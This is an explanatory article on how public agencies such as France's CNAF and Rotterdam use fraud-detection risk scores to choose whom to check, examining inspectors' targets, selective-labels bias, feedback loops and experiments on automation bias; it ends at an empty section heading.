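# Fraud-detection risk scores, inspectors' targets and the choice of whom to check

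## How a risk score becomes a list of people to check

A fraud-detection risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person's or firm's file is to contain an error, an overpayment or a fraud. A public agency computes it from the data it holds on them. Benefit offices and tax authorities cannot examine everyone, so many of them use such scores to choose whom to check. A check may be a letter asking for payslips, a home visit or a full tax audit. The inspector who carries it out has different titles in different places. Courts, auditors and researchers now consider whether the score only helps with the choice or in practice determines it.

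### From old checks to new ones

France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, pays family, housing and income support to 13.8 million households. Its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* describes in unusual detail how the fund builds its scoring model from past checks. Every year, inspectors check 6,000 files drawn at random. Two years of these checks gave CNAF's statisticians 12,000 files for which they knew both the household's circumstances and whether the payments had been correct. They chose to have the model predict overpayments totalling at least €600 that had lasted at least six months. About 18% of the sampled files contained one.

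The statisticians fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that gives each characteristic of a household a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are the characteristics and the b's their weights. The weights are easier to read as multipliers of the odds (e raised to the power of b). In one of CNAF's two current models, a child over 19 in the household multiplies the odds of a long overpayment by 1.5, and an average of more than €250 a month in the in-work benefit, the *prime d'activité*, multiplies them by 2.7. A household whose probability would otherwise be 18% has odds of 18 to 82, or 0.22. The grown child raises the odds to 0.33, a probability of about 25%, and the in-work benefit then raises the probability to about 47%. Nobody in this household has done anything suspicious, but parents easily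 forget to declare what a grown child earns, and the benefit has complicated rules.

CNAF scores every household each month and gives inspectors a list sorted from highest score to lowest. Inspectors use the list and other information to choose whom to check, and they plan home visits to reduce travel. They must also leave a minimum interval between score-based checks of the same household, which has been 24 months since March 2026. Inspectors check documents or carry out the check on the spot, and may find an overpayment, an underpayment that the fund makes good, or nothing. Fraud is a separate finding because it requires intent. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, points out in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) that no automated system can detect intent. In 2024, 7% of CNAF's score-based checks ended in a finding of fraud.

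Besides risk scores, the fund uses inconsistencies between databases, tips from partner bodies and its random draw to choose whom to check. It counts 166,000 score-based checks in 2024, under 1% of its total of 31.5 million, but 92% of that total were automatic corrections from data exchanges. Scores accounted for 46% of on-the-spot checks, which can involve an inspector visiting someone's home.

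Other agencies have trained their models on a different set of past checks. Rotterdam, which gave its welfare recipients risk scores from 2017 to 2021, trained its model on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to a story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, and found that those cases were not representative of the city's recipients as a whole. Rotterdam also rebuilt the model every year with the newest results, so whatever influenced the choice of whom to check one year could also influence it the next. CNAF keeps its model unchanged for several years to prevent this.

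### Where the line falls

The simplest way to turn scores into a selection is for the agency to flag every case above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.8. The workload then varies with the scores, but whether one person is selected does not depend on anyone else's score.

An agency may instead work out how many checks its staff can carry out and take that many cases from the top of the list, so the cut-off is the score of the last case taken. A claimant whose circumstances have not changed can then be selected because the office has hired two more inspectors, or because other people's scores have fallen. Rotterdam set the number of invitations each year, and according to Lighthouse Reports, on average about 1,000 of the city's roughly 30,000 benefit recipients were selected for investigation as the "riskiest".

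When inspectors work down a ranked list from the top, as in France, nobody needs to announce a cut-off, because the checks stop where working time runs out. Inspectors check the top case early and the bottom one perhaps never, and doing more checks takes them further down the list. Under a fixed cut-off or an annual number, they check every flagged case if the agency keeps to its plan. Inspectors sometimes deliberately skip a flagged case or check an unflagged one, and this is called an override.

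### Opening a check and drawing a conclusion

A risk score can influence two human decisions, whether to open a check and what to conclude from it. Rotterdam describes these as separate in its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*. The city states that the model only helped determine who was invited to an interview, and that an income consultant then investigated each case in the same way, whatever had prompted the invitation, and decided whether the benefit was lawful.

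The consultant's review is a real safeguard against a wrong finding, but it doesn't prevent a needless invitation. By the time the consultant concludes that all is in order, the claimant has already gathered the papers and sat through the interview. So an official who says that "a person decides" may be right about the conclusion without saying who chose the case.

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) recounts how Michigan used its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud over two years without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The case is the standard warning about automated fraud detection, but it can't be used to judge how well inspectors correct risk scores, because no inspectors were involved.

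Where an inspector decides whether to open a check, the worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. The French ombudsman mentions it together with anchoring, the difficulty of letting go of a first impression. An inspector may open a check on a high-scoring household even though a letter in the file already explains the odd income figure. Later, knowing that the case came from the top of the list, the same inspector may mistake a transfer from a relative for undeclared earnings. The score's effect on conclusions is harder to trace in records than its effect on which checks are opened, because a finding looks the same whether or not the inspector would have reached it without the score.

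### What a check costs the person checked

The Défenseur des droits says that checks cause worry, take time and sometimes involve burdensome paperwork, and argues that repeatedly checking the same people can amount to unequal treatment. The ombudsman adds that most people checked have neither committed fraud nor made an error, citing 49,000 files that the family branch classed as fraudulent in 2024, against 2.5 million checks on documents or on the spot. That is about 2%, but it excludes honest mistakes, which are far more common.

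The burden depends on the kind of check. In Rotterdam, some flagged recipients had to send bank statements and proof of address. Others got home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes, according to Lighthouse Reports. One woman the city investigated told reporters that it took her two years to recover. People visited unannounced also have no chance to read up on their rights or arrange for a friend or translator to be present. The ombudsman, however, cites the sociologist Hana Bouhired-Lacheraf, who found that more vulnerable claimants may prefer a home visit to a letter, especially if they read French poorly, because they can ask the inspector what is wanted.

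### Ten thousand claimants

Suppose an office pays 10,000 claimants and overpays 500 of them. The base rate, the share of all cases with something wrong, is 5%. The office scores everyone, and inspectors check the 200 claimants with the highest scores and find overpayments in 50 of those cases.

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and checked | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 450 | 9,350 | 9,800 |
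| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The hit rate, the share of checks that find an overpayment, is 25%. Checking 200 claimants at random would find about 10 overpayments, so the model does five times better than chance. It still produces 150 false positives, flagged cases in which nothing is wrong, and misses 450 of the 500 overpaid claimants.

Much of the disagreement over such systems comes from people reading different parts of this table. Three quarters of the claimants flagged were paid correctly, but the office flagged only 1.6% of all the claimants it paid correctly. Both figures are correct, so an official can quote the small one and a critic the large one without error.

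The office's own records would show only the top row. Nobody has checked the other 9,800, so the 450 go unrecorded. An office that checks only high scorers can report a good hit rate for years without learning what it misses. Random checks provide an estimate of the rest, which is one reason the ombudsman wants French agencies to keep some.

### The case for scoring

Agencies score cases because inspectors are scarce. CNAF gives limited staff as its reason for ranking them. *Risk Profiling*, a World Bank primer by Tesliuc and Grigoras, gives an example in which a check costs $10 and each case found is worth $100. A thousand untargeted checks at a base rate of 5% would cost $10,000 and bring in $5,000. If targeting raised the hit rate to 50%, a thousand checks would bring in $50,000 for the same cost.

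The 50% is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. At these costs, an agency breaks even at a hit rate of 10%, well below the imaginary office's 25%. According to Rotterdam's evaluation, which Lighthouse Reports obtained, the city's model was only 50% better than random selection. If that means the hit rate was 1.5 times as high, a 5% base rate becomes a 7.5% hit rate, and the thousand checks lose money. The calculation also leaves out the time and worry of the people checked.

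Tesliuc and Grigoras count checking fewer correctly paid people as a reason in favour of scoring. So does Rotterdam, which told residents that those less likely to have special circumstances would receive an invitation less often. In the example, the office would have to check about 1,000 people at random to find 50 overpayments, and 950 of them would have been paid correctly. If it used the score and stopped at 50 overpayments, it would check only 150 correctly paid people. But if it makes 200 checks either way, that number falls only from 190 to 150, and most of the gain goes to the agency, which finds more overpayments. CNAF expects to do more score-based checks, because pre-filled income declarations have made many of its other checks obsolete.

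Instead of using a risk score or random selection, inspectors can pick cases from their own knowledge. Tesliuc and Grigoras warn that this raises the risk of corruption and leaves blind spots. The Défenseur des droits accepts that a model may avoid the prejudices of officials who choose files by hand, but objects that it can lead to too many checks on certain groups.

The National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public spending auditor, estimates that fraud and error across government cost taxpayers £55 billion to £81 billion in 2023–24. Its report *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error could save government billions* describes significant returns where public bodies have used data analytics, which includes more than risk scores, but savings so far are modest compared with what the NAO thinks achievable. The NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports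 estimated savings of £4.4 million from one model, which has flagged suspect claims for advances of the benefit Universal Credit since May 2022.

### An aid to selection, or a decisive score

The agencies say that the score aids selection and a person decides. In its press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), CNAF says that inspectors use the score among other information, that they may take account of practical constraints, and that the decision to check remains human.

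A coalition of French organisations disputes this before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. Fifteen organisations brought the case, and ten more joined in January 2026. In their press release, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), published by the lawyers' union SAF, they call the number a suspicion score and maintain that it is used to choose whom to check.

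Critics allege that the score in practice decides who gets checked, because changing a household's rank changes its chance of a check and overrides are rare. This could be true even if an inspector signs every file. To test it, critics would need to compare how often similar households at different ranks are checked. Showing that high scorers get more checks would not be enough, since an experienced inspector might have picked many of the same households without the score.

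Counting overrides is not simple, because inspectors' choices don't always reflect their view of the score. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics committee working group, records that 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more under the previous model went twelve months without a check, and that inspectors checked almost all of the top 1%. An inspector may pass over a household because it is a long drive away, without judging the score to be wrong. An inspector with a target for checks, errors found or euros recovered has a reason to stay near the top of the list whatever they think of the model.

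## How a cut-off and a target steer an inspector in theory

Suppose an inspector has to make 200 checks this year and find errors in 50 of them. She has a low opinion of the risk score, but she has noticed that 30% of the cases she takes from the list contain an error, against 15% of the cases she picks herself. She could expect to find 30 errors if she picked all 200 cases herself, and 60 if she took them all from the list. To expect 50, she has to take two thirds of her cases from the list.

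This inspector keeps to the list because her own choices don't turn up enough errors to meet her target. She doesn't have automation bias, and she may read each file with an open mind and think the model crude.

### How much of the list a target requires

Let N be the number of checks, T the number of errors the inspector must find, h₁ the hit rate of listed cases and h₀ the hit rate of cases of her own choosing. If she takes a share s of her checks from the list, she can expect N × (s·h₁ + (1 − s)·h₀) errors. That has to be at least T, so as long as the list has the higher hit rate,

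s ≥ (T/N − h₀) / (h₁ − h₀)

In the example T/N is 0.25, so the share is 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, which is 134 checks. Each extra error in the target leaves her almost seven fewer checks to choose freely.

| Target (errors in 200 checks) | Smallest share from the list | Checks from the list | Checks of her own choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 0 | 200 |
| 40 | one third | 67 | 133 |
| 50 | two thirds | 134 | 66 |
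| 60 | all | 200 | 0 |

She can't reach a target of 70 through her choice of cases alone. She would have to examine them more thoroughly or record as errors things she would otherwise let pass.

The result also depends on how good she is without the list. An experienced inspector who finds errors in 22% of the cases she picks herself needs only 75 listed cases to reach 50 errors, and one who finds them in 25% needs none. So a target makes the score decisive mainly where the list does much better than the inspectors. The agency also has most to gain from the list there, so it is not necessarily bad for the score to be decisive.

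The formula is based on averages, so an inspector who takes exactly 134 cases from the list still has about a 46% chance of ending the year with fewer than 50 errors, assuming that the cases are independent. If she takes all 200 from the list, that chance drops to about 5%. An inspector who expects trouble for missing the target will therefore leave herself much less choice than the formula allows.

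The order of the list matters too, because the top should contain more errors than the bottom. Suppose the hit rate is 40% in the top half of the 200 listed cases and 20% in the bottom half, which still averages 30%. The inspector can now reach 50 by checking the top 80, with 32 expected errors, and choosing the other 120 cases herself, with 18. A case in the top 80 is then almost certain to be checked, but being listed in the bottom half makes little difference to whether a case is checked. If the office raises its cut-off so that only the top 100 reach her, she has to choose the other 100 cases herself and can expect 55 errors in all. If all 200 are on the list and her target is 60, she still has to check every one.

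A target for errors discourages overrides based on mercy or fairness, but not those based on better information. If a letter in the file explains the odd income figure, a check would probably find nothing, so skipping the case helps the inspector reach 50. But if she skips a household because it has just had a death in the family, or because she thinks a third check in five years is unfair, she gives up a 30% chance of finding an error for a 15% one.

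### Counting checks or money instead

An inspector may depart from the ranking to choose cases that are quick to check if the target is for completed checks, or cases involving large sums if it is for money recovered. The figures below are invented, but the differences between the kinds of case are plausible.

| Kind of case | Hours per check | Hit rate | Average sum when found | Checks per 100 hours | Errors per 100 hours | Money per 100 hours |
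|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household at the top of the list | 5 | 30% | €900 | 20 | 6 | €5,400 |
| Letter asking for one payslip | 1 | 5% | €300 | 100 | 5 | €1,500 |
| Self-employed claimant lower down | 15 | 20% | €6,000 | 7 | 1.3 | €8,000 |

Three inspectors may have the same list of people, ranked by risk score, and still check different people because their targets differ. The one who has to find errors works from the top of the list, and she is the only one who lets the score decide whom to check. The one who has to complete checks sends out letters, mostly to people with nothing to correct. The one who has to recover money spends her time on the self-employed.

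A target gives inspectors more reason to follow the model's ranking when it measures roughly what the model predicts. CNAF's model predicts long-lasting overpayments, so a target for finding them would keep inspectors near the top of its list. A target in euros might not, because a household's probability of having been overpaid doesn't indicate the size of the overpayment. Researchers have simulated how such choices affect US tax audits.

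### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides her attention between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. For an inspector, the measured task might be finding errors, while the unmeasured ones include listening to the claimant's explanation, noticing that a household receives too little, and explaining what it should declare next time.

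In a simple version, a worker spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ on another. The burden of her effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on her total hours, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. The employer can measure only the result of t₂, and pays αx + β, where x is the measured result, α the bonus rate and β a fixed wage. With any positive bonus rate, only hours on the measured task raise her pay, so she spends no time on the unmeasured one. With no bonus, she still works until work stops being pleasant, and she doesn't mind how she splits those hours, so the employer can ask for the split it wants. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay only a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

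Few public inspectors earn a bonus for each error they find. Targets affect them through appraisals, promotions and awkward meetings with a manager, which probably influence them less than a bonus would. The extreme result also assumes that the tasks compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if work on one task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measured one is stronger. Reading a file carefully helps an inspector both find errors and treat the claimant fairly, so a modest target could improve both. But explaining the rules to a claimant who has made no mistake doesn't help find errors, and it takes time away from the next check.

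Their paper also suggests that an employer who can't measure performance well can restrict what workers do instead of rewarding results. An inspectorate would then tell inspectors which cases to take, so the score would determine whom they check because they had been instructed to follow it. The employer can also split the work, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to some staff and the rest to others. An agency could do this by having a separate team, with no target for errors, advise claimants and carry out random checks.

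Goodhart's law warns of the same kind of problem. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts using it to control people (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart wasn't arguing against targets in general. In an inspectorate, the pattern might be that inspectors who find many errors also work carefully. Once managers demand 50 errors from everyone, some inspectors will reach 50 by recording trivial ones, and the count becomes a poorer guide to who works carefully.

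Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe several ways people gamed Soviet production targets and ask whether the same happened in the English health service. Two of them affect how much of the list an inspector needs. With a ratchet effect, managers base next year's target on this year's result. An inspector who finds 60 errors when she needed 50 may get a target of 60 next year and lose the 66 checks she could have chosen herself, so she has a reason to stop at 51 or 52. With a threshold effect, people who have reached the target let their performance slip back towards it. An inspector who has her 50 errors by October can ignore the list until January.

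*Improving public services ambitious targets tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research by his university, the LSE, reports that targets with sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important and staff can't easily manipulate the figures. It gives hospital waiting times as an example. In policing, it reports, the targets were only proxies, and pressure to meet them could make performance worse. A target for errors looks more like the policing case, because the inspector who has to meet it also decides what counts as an error.

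A measure can also fail at its extremes without anybody manipulating it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, picking the highest values of the measure does little harm. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the top values, a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so ranking cases by probability leaves less room for this problem. Predicted sums of money have no such upper limit, so if an agency ranks cases by expected recovery, the top of its list could consist largely of the model's largest overestimates.

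### Learning only from the people checked

The inspector's choices also affect next year's list. Training a model requires labels, which are the recorded results of checks, and people who aren't checked have no label.

Suppose an office has two groups of claimants, and 10% of each group have an error. It checks 50 people from each and, by luck, finds seven errors in the first group (14%) and three in the second (6%). The next year it sends all its inspectors to the first group. The hit rate there falls back towards 10%, but that is still higher than 6%, so the office never returns to the second group. More checks of the first group will not correct the mistake, because only checks of the second group could show that its error rate is higher than 6%.

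Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The standard example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge releases him. Similarly, an inspectorate has results only for the cases it checks. Comparing more cases of the same kind isn't enough, because inspectors also see things they don't record. If an inspector opens a check after an evasive phone call, that household may differ from an unchecked one with identical data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

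Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. An analyst of benefit checks could start with the office that checks the largest share of its claimants, because it leaves the fewest results unknown. She would then use the model to drop checks from that office until the number matched a less busy office's, and compare the errors found in the remaining checks with those the less busy office found. This works only if the two offices have similar claimants.

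No method can recover results for people who have no chance of being checked. Standard corrections assume that everyone has some chance of entering the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because the cases that look easiest to humans never get a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still reports only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker sees information that the data don't record. A single answer requires assuming that selection depends only on recorded information and that similar cases could have been selected or not.

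Feedback can also enlarge a real but small difference. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine one police officer who patrols two areas. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The officer records crimes without error.

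If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on how many balls each area had at the start. If one has a rate of 10% and the other 11%, the second area's share of patrols tends to 100%, although a split proportional to the crime rates would give it about 52%. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimated drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its simulated share still rose to 100%.

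Residents' crime reports reach the police regardless of where officers are patrolling, which weakens the effect. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the area with the 11% rate 53.6% of the patrols. Similarly, a benefit office learns of some errors without a score-based check, for example when a claimant corrects a declaration or two databases disagree.

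The proof doesn't apply directly to most benefit models. The urn model counts discovered crimes without dividing by the number of patrols, so an area gets a worse record simply because the officer goes there more. A model that estimates the chance of an error per check avoids that mistake. Rotterdam retrained its model every year on past investigations. The greater danger there was the one in the two-group example, where a group with few checks keeps whatever estimate it happened to get. CNAF's random draw protects against both problems.

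Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovery less weight the more likely the visit was. Survey statisticians do the same. If a household had a 1 in 100 chance of being checked, its result represents 100 households, but if it was certain to be checked, its result represents only that household. The method can be used only when each household's chance of a check is known, and it fails for households that had no chance of one.

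### An inspector who expects a fault

Reweighting also assumes that the results are true. Ensign and colleagues say that once discovered crime no longer reflects real crime, runaway feedback remains and their solutions may stop working.

Suppose an inspector checks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged households. In each group, 20 have a clear error and another 20 have something doubtful, such as an unexplained bank transfer. She gives unflagged households the benefit of the doubt and records only the 20 clear errors. She is more suspicious of flagged households, so she also records half of their doubtful cases as errors, for a total of 30. The recorded hit rate is therefore 30% for flagged households and 20% for unflagged ones, even though both groups have the same mix of cases.

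If statisticians train the next model on these results, it will give high scores to households that resemble the flagged ones. Weighting the results changes how much each one counts, but it doesn't correct errors that were wrongly recorded. To find 50 errors in 200 checks, the inspector now has to take half her cases from the list, although the people on it are no more likely to have made an error. If she treated both groups alike, the list wouldn't help her meet the target.

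An inspector may do this without having a target, and one who needs two more errors in December has a reason to do it even if they don't trust the score. Experiments can test whether people do become more suspicious when a machine flags a case. An agency can reduce the risk by not telling inspectors why a case was selected, so that flagged and random cases look the same.

### What random checks buy and cost

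If an office picks some cases at random, it learns how common errors are across all cases, including those with low scores. It also gets new labels from cases that weren't selected using the last model's scores. Random checks might deter some fraud too, since a claimant who knows how to keep a low score would otherwise not expect to be checked. But deterrence works only on people who know about the random checks, and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

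Choosing some checks at random lowers the hit rate. The imaginary office with 10,000 claimants found 50 errors in 200 checks from its list. If it chose 20 of those checks at random instead, it would expect one error from them rather than five, and 46 in all. It would also learn very little, because one error in 20 checks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points either way, it would need more than 400 random checks. CNAF, with 12,000 over two years, can estimate its 18% rate to within about 0.7 points. A small office would have to collect random checks over several years or pool them with other offices.

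Random checks can increase the score's influence on whom an inspector checks. If the inspector with a target of 50 has to make 20 random checks at a hit rate of 5%, she needs 49 errors from the other 180 checks. She must then take 147 of those checks from the list, or 82% instead of two thirds. The agency can avoid this by leaving random checks out of the target.

Random audits also take up staff time. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examines this for companies that approve low-scoring payments automatically, may block high-scoring ones, and send the rest to human reviewers. In Deng's framework, a company may approve a group of payments without review only if random audits of similar payments show that the share of fraud is below a set limit. It must also add an allowance for the age of the audits, because fraud may have changed since. Without some assumption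 about how fast fraud changes, no number of old audits can guarantee that today's payments are safe.

The number of audits a company needs rises quickly as its evidence ages. Suppose the limit is 2% fraud and the company wants 95% confidence in a single test. By Deng's formula, 149 audits that find no fraud are enough if the results are recent. If the allowance for age takes up half the limit, the company needs 299.

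Deng tried different audit rates on a set of online payments, with results arriving three days late. When 5% of payments went to a random audit, reviewers had to look at 27.0% of all payments, because the company had too little evidence to approve more of them automatically. At a 10% audit rate, the reviewers' share fell to 23.2%. It rose to 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%, because the audits took up the reviewers' time. On a set of card payments with a 10% audit rate, the company had enough evidence to act automatically 25.4% of the time if results came at once, but only 2.9% of the time if they came seven hours late. The delay can be much longer for benefit checks, which can take months.

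Deng simulated the audits, and none of the data came from a public agency, so a benefit office can't copy the 10%. The trade-off should still apply. An office that never checks low scorers is in effect approving them automatically, and it needs recent random checks to know whether that is justified.

### How to test whether a score is decisive

People with high scores may get more checks even if the scores don't influence inspectors. Two offices could each check 40% of the highest-scoring households and 1% of the others for different reasons. In one, inspectors work down the list of scores. In the other, nobody has seen the scores, but experienced inspectors look for grown children and irregular earnings, which the model also uses. The correlation between scores and checks is the same in both offices, but reordering the list would change who gets a visit only in the first. The underlying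 difficulty, which D'Amour (2025) identifies in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a system come from the same decisions one wants to improve.

The chance of a check in each score band is still worth publishing, as CNAF's figures for its highest scores suggest. If inspectors check 95% of the top band and 60% of the next, they have little discretion over the top band and some over the next. If the chance is much the same in every band, the score is probably not decisive. These figures are far more informative when an agency also calculates scores in a few randomly chosen offices without showing anyone the scores. Comparing those offices with the rest then gives an estimate of the effect of seeing the list.

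Where the agency uses a fixed cut-off, an analyst can compare households just above and just below it. A household with a score of 0.81 is hardly riskier than one with 0.79. If 45% of households just above a cut-off of 0.80 get a check and 4% of those just below do, the flag probably accounts for the 41-point difference. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it requires that nothing else changes at 0.80 and that nobody can adjust a score to move it across the cut-off. It applies only to households near the cut-off, so it can't show how inspectors treat a household with a score of 0.97. Where inspectors work down a list until the year ends, there may be no jump in the share of households checked.

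An agency should count both the flagged households that inspectors skip and the unflagged ones they add. If inspectors skip 10 of 200 flagged households and add 10 of the 9,800 that weren't flagged, they have overridden 5% of the list but checked only about 0.1% of the households outside it. Few overrides may mean that inspectors defer to the score, that they agree with it, or that their target leaves them no choice. Many overrides may only mean that some flagged households are a long drive away. Inspectors should therefore record a reason for each override, and the agency should separate the cases they reject from those they postpone. To learn whether the rejections were right, the agency would have to check a random sample of the skipped households.

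The timing of overrides can help show whether an inspector follows the list because of her target or because of automation bias. If she uses the list only to reach 50 errors, she should start choosing more of her own cases once she has found them, unless she fears a higher target next year. An inspector who trusts the score has no reason to change at that point. Comparing similar offices with different targets would also help.

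The most convincing test is for an agency to put households with nearly equal scores in random order and see whether those near the top get more checks. Since chance alone determines their places, a difference must come from the order. The agency loses little by doing this, because it has no good reason to prefer one of these households to another. But shuffling only households with scores between 0.85 and 0.90 doesn't show what would happen if a household's score rose from 0.50 to 0.90. It also doesn't show whether inspectors respond to the scores themselves. To test that, the agency could keep the order the same and hide the scores from a random half of its inspectors.

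## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists began testing, often in simulated cockpits, whether people make worse decisions with a machine's advice than without it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one such experiment in 1999. Participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

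People make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission when they act on a wrong alert despite other evidence. An inspector with a ranked list can make both. She makes an error of omission if a claimant near the bottom tells her by phone that he has a second job and she ignores it because his score is low. Opening a check on a household because it is near the top, even though a letter in the file already explains its odd income, is an error of commission.

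Most of the fraud and error that a list misses is in files the inspector never opens, so she can't have disregarded the evidence in them.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to attention. They found that experts and beginners alike monitor a machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. But cockpit aids are right nearly all the time, whereas in the imaginary office with 10,000 claimants, three quarters of those flagged had been paid correctly. So it wasn't obvious that officials would trust a risk score the way pilots trust an instrument.

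### A score against a written assessment

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands. Each participant played a member of a school board that had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. They saw a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score that predicted her future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the others that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

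The teacher with the worst written assessment never had the lowest score, so participants couldn't follow both the assessment and the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
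| Second, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Third, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The first experiment found no automation bias, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. If 11.9% of participants follow consultants, the share who follow the algorithm could be anywhere from about 7% to 18%, given the margin of error. Combining the first and second experiments narrows this range to roughly 8% to 15%, compared with 10.5% for consultants.

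In both experiments, about four fifths of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. In the first, 11.2% of those who saw an algorithm's score dismissed the third teacher, whom neither the score nor the written assessment had put last. Only slightly more dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, so a low score with a claimed accuracy of 95% seems to have changed very few participants' decisions.

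The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. They took part weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute the distrust to the scandal rather than to a general dislike of algorithms among civil servants.

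The comparison tests whether people trust a machine more than a human expert. An inspector who defers equally to a risk score and to a colleague's tip would show no automation bias on this measure, even though the score would still determine whom she checks. Testing the score's influence would require a third group that saw no score. The best evidence here that the score had little influence is that few participants followed it, whether it was attributed to a machine or to an expert.

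### When the advice fits a stereotype

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or one's prior view. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the others, all three teachers had typical Dutch names.

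Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent in the second experiment, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as evidence of selective adherence, but it is weak evidence. The difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 in a two-sided test). The one-sided test is defensible because they registered their prediction in advance.

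Nearly all the difference came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the scores. In that group, 12.9% dismissed El Amrani and 6.2% dismissed the teacher with a Dutch name. With an algorithm's score, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. This gap between the two groups may be due to chance, so the experiment can't show that algorithms reduce the effect of stereotypes, but it gives little support to the fear that they increase it.

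Only the low-scoring teacher had the Moroccan name, so some participants may have dismissed her out of prejudice and ignored the score. Giving the name to a high-scoring teacher as well would have separated the two explanations.

The civil servants did the opposite. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% dismissed the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% the one with a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination, at least for a while. They find this more plausible than two other explanations, that professional training had made the civil servants fairer or that they wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with government links. Nobody can be sure without a similar survey from before the scandal.

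American research on criminal courts also points to selective adherence. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed a risk score more when it rated a black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk. Stevenson found in court records that Kentucky judges tended to accept low scores for white defendants but override similar scores for black defendants.

This pattern would matter for benefit checks even if it were modest, because agencies rely on inspectors to notice when a score is wrong. An inspector who expects trouble from a certain kind of household is least likely to notice when the model wrongly flags one.

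### Police officers, recruiters and cadets

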